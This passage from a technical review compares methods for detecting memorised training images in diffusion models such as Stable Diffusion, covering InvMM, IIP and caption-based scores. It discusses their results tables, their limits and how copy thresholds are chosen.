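| Stable Diffusion v1.4 | 76 / 50 | Training loss, with captions | 1.000 | 100% |
| Stable Diffusion v1.4 | 76 / 50 | InvMM, with captions | 1.000 | 100% |
| Stable Diffusion v1.4 | 76 / 50 | InvMM, without captions | 0.994 | 84.2% |

InvMM's advantage on CIFAR-10 may be smaller than it looks. The program that detects copies made many mistakes on such small images, and Ma and colleagues corrected them by hand. For Stable Diffusion, captions make the task easy for both methods, so InvMM is most useful when the caption is missing or doesn't trigger the copy.

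#### Duplicates and long training

To study duplicates, Ma and colleagues trained models on 2,500 CelebA-HQ faces and 6,000 FFHQ faces, repeating 250 and 600 of them several times. InvMM scores fell as the number of repeats rose. Random sampling confirmed the trend:

| Copies of each repeated face | CelebA-HQ faces found in 10,000 samples | FFHQ faces found in 10,000 samples |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
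| 5 | 65 | 2 |
| 10 | 237 | 186 |
| 15 | 245 | 323 |
| 20 | 231 | 375 |

Longer training had a similar effect. A model trained on 250 faces reproduced none of them after 943 passes through the data, 120 after three times as many passes, and 181 after four times as many. InvMM scores fell here too.

In Ma and colleagues' samples after the longest training, the model trained on 250 faces reproduced 181 of them, while the model trained on 2,500 reproduced 3. This suggests that the size of the dataset matters even when the number of passes is the same, though they conclude from the scores that it matters little.

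They also report that the faces with the lowest scores were the ones that sampling reproduced, but for the model trained on 250 faces, the agreement is no better than chance. After triple-length training, 120 faces appeared in the samples, and the reported overlap implies that 59 of them were among the 120 with the lowest scores. Picking 120 faces at random would give about 58. After the longest training, the overlap was 131 out of 181, which is also what chance predicts. Ten thousand samples are a noisy guide to which faces the model reproduces most readily, but a useful ranking should still have beaten chance. On CIFAR-10, the overlap was 89 out of 99, against about 9 by chance. InvMM therefore seems good at separating strongly memorised images from ordinary ones and at comparing models, but it may not rank similar images within one model.

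#### Members with high scores

Ma and colleagues also used InvMM as a membership test on the FFHQ models. It improved with duplication and longer training, but SecMI did better. Some faces outside the training set had lower scores than some members, and noise drawn from their fitted Gaussians reproduced them almost perfectly. (The first version took these outside faces from CelebA-HQ, a different collection, but the revised version used other FFHQ faces and found the same.)

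Ma and colleagues describe such faces from outside the training set as more memorised than some faces in it. "Easier to reach" would be clearer, since a model can't have memorised a picture it wasn't trained on. As with reconstruction error, a plain face may score low whether or not it was in the training set.

### Disturbing the reconstruction

Jiang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Image-level Memorization Detection via Inversion-based Inference Perturbation*, detect memorised images without captions by looking for a poor reconstruction. They noticed that replacing the caption with a meaningless one late in sampling visibly changed the picture when Stable Diffusion was reproducing a training image, but hardly changed other pictures.

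Their method, IIP, creates a similar disturbance for any image:

1. Invert the image with the null embedding, but only for 20 of 50 steps, so that most of its content survives.
2. Start from a random prompt and adjust its embedding until its noise predictions are close to the null predictions for a noisy version of the image. Keep the embedding itself close to the null embedding too.
3. Sample back to a clean latent with the adjusted embedding.
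4. Measure the distance between the original latent and the result, and the average gap between the prompt and null predictions along the way.

Memorised images have larger values on both measures. A large gap could also explain the large distance, through the same kind of mismatch between inversion and sampling that guidance causes.

They tested IIP on 152 memorised images and 1,200 other images from Stable Diffusion v1.4's training data. None of the methods in the table used captions.

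| Method | AUC | True positives at 1% |
|---|---|---|
| PIA | 0.507 | 0% |
| SecMI | 0.584 | 0% |
| DDIM inversion and sampling | 0.938 | 38.8% |
| IIP, gap between predictions | 0.995 | 84.2% |
| IIP, distance between latents | 0.999 | 98.7% |

Both groups consist of training images, so a membership test should not be expected to separate them, and SecMI and PIA barely do. IIP's distance measure still reached an AUC of 0.996 when Jiang and colleagues flipped, rotated or recoloured the images.

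But the memorised images may also look different from the others. If posters and product pictures are duplicated online more often than holiday photographs, a classifier like Blind might separate the groups too. Jiang and colleagues didn't test this. An even better test would be to apply IIP to the same 152 images with a model that never trained on them. If IIP still flagged them, it would be responding to the kind of picture and not to memorisation.

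### When the caption is known

Detection is much faster if the caption that triggers a copy is available. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting, Explaining, and Mitigating Memorization in Diffusion Models*, observed that a memorised caption leads to the same picture from almost any starting noise. To do this, the caption has to steer the latent strongly, which makes the difference between the prompt and null predictions unusually large. Their score is the average length of this difference over the sampling steps.

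The test data for the method were 500 captions known to trigger copies and 2,000 other prompts. With a single picture and the first sampling step, the method had an AUC of 0.960 and found 76.0% of the memorised captions at a false-positive rate of 1%. This took 0.2 seconds. Using the first 10 steps raised the share to 94.4%. An older approach, which generates many pictures from one prompt and checks whether they are alike, took 40 seconds with 16 pictures and found 52.3% of the memorised captions.

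In *Broken Memories*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measure how far the latent moves at each step and compare this with the usual range for 50 ordinary prompts. Movements far outside that range suggest memorisation. With eight pictures per prompt, they found 99.2% of the same 500 captions over a full run, against 98.8% for Wen and colleagues' score. With one picture, the figures were 90.4% and 91.4%. Similar results are expected, because Huang and colleagues show that the movement is roughly proportional to the gap for memorised captions. The main practical advantage of their method is that it can correct the latent during sampling, without restarting.

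These tests suit a company that wants to stop its service from returning copies, because the company sees every prompt. A photographer usually doesn't know which caption the training data attached to a picture, and that caption may not be the prompt that triggers the copy.

### What counts as a copy

The studies mostly use SSCD, the copy detector that Kowalczuk and colleagues also used, to decide what counts as a copy. The number of memorised images depends heavily on the similarity threshold. Jiang and colleagues found 152 memorised images in Stable Diffusion v1.4 with a similarity above 0.7, 743 above 0.5 and 1,626 above 0.4. The lower thresholds include partial copies, which are harder to detect. At a false-positive rate of 1%, IIP detected 98.7% of the memorised images at the 0.7 threshold, 77.4% at 0.5 and 68.9% at 0.4.

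For Stable Diffusion, the 76 images, the 152 images and the 500 captions all come from a 2023 study by Ryan Webster, which looked for training captions that produce copies. The main test of every method has therefore used images that were already fairly easy to extract. The three duplicated images that InvMM found through other prompts are too few to show how well any of these methods would detect memorised images that are harder to extract.
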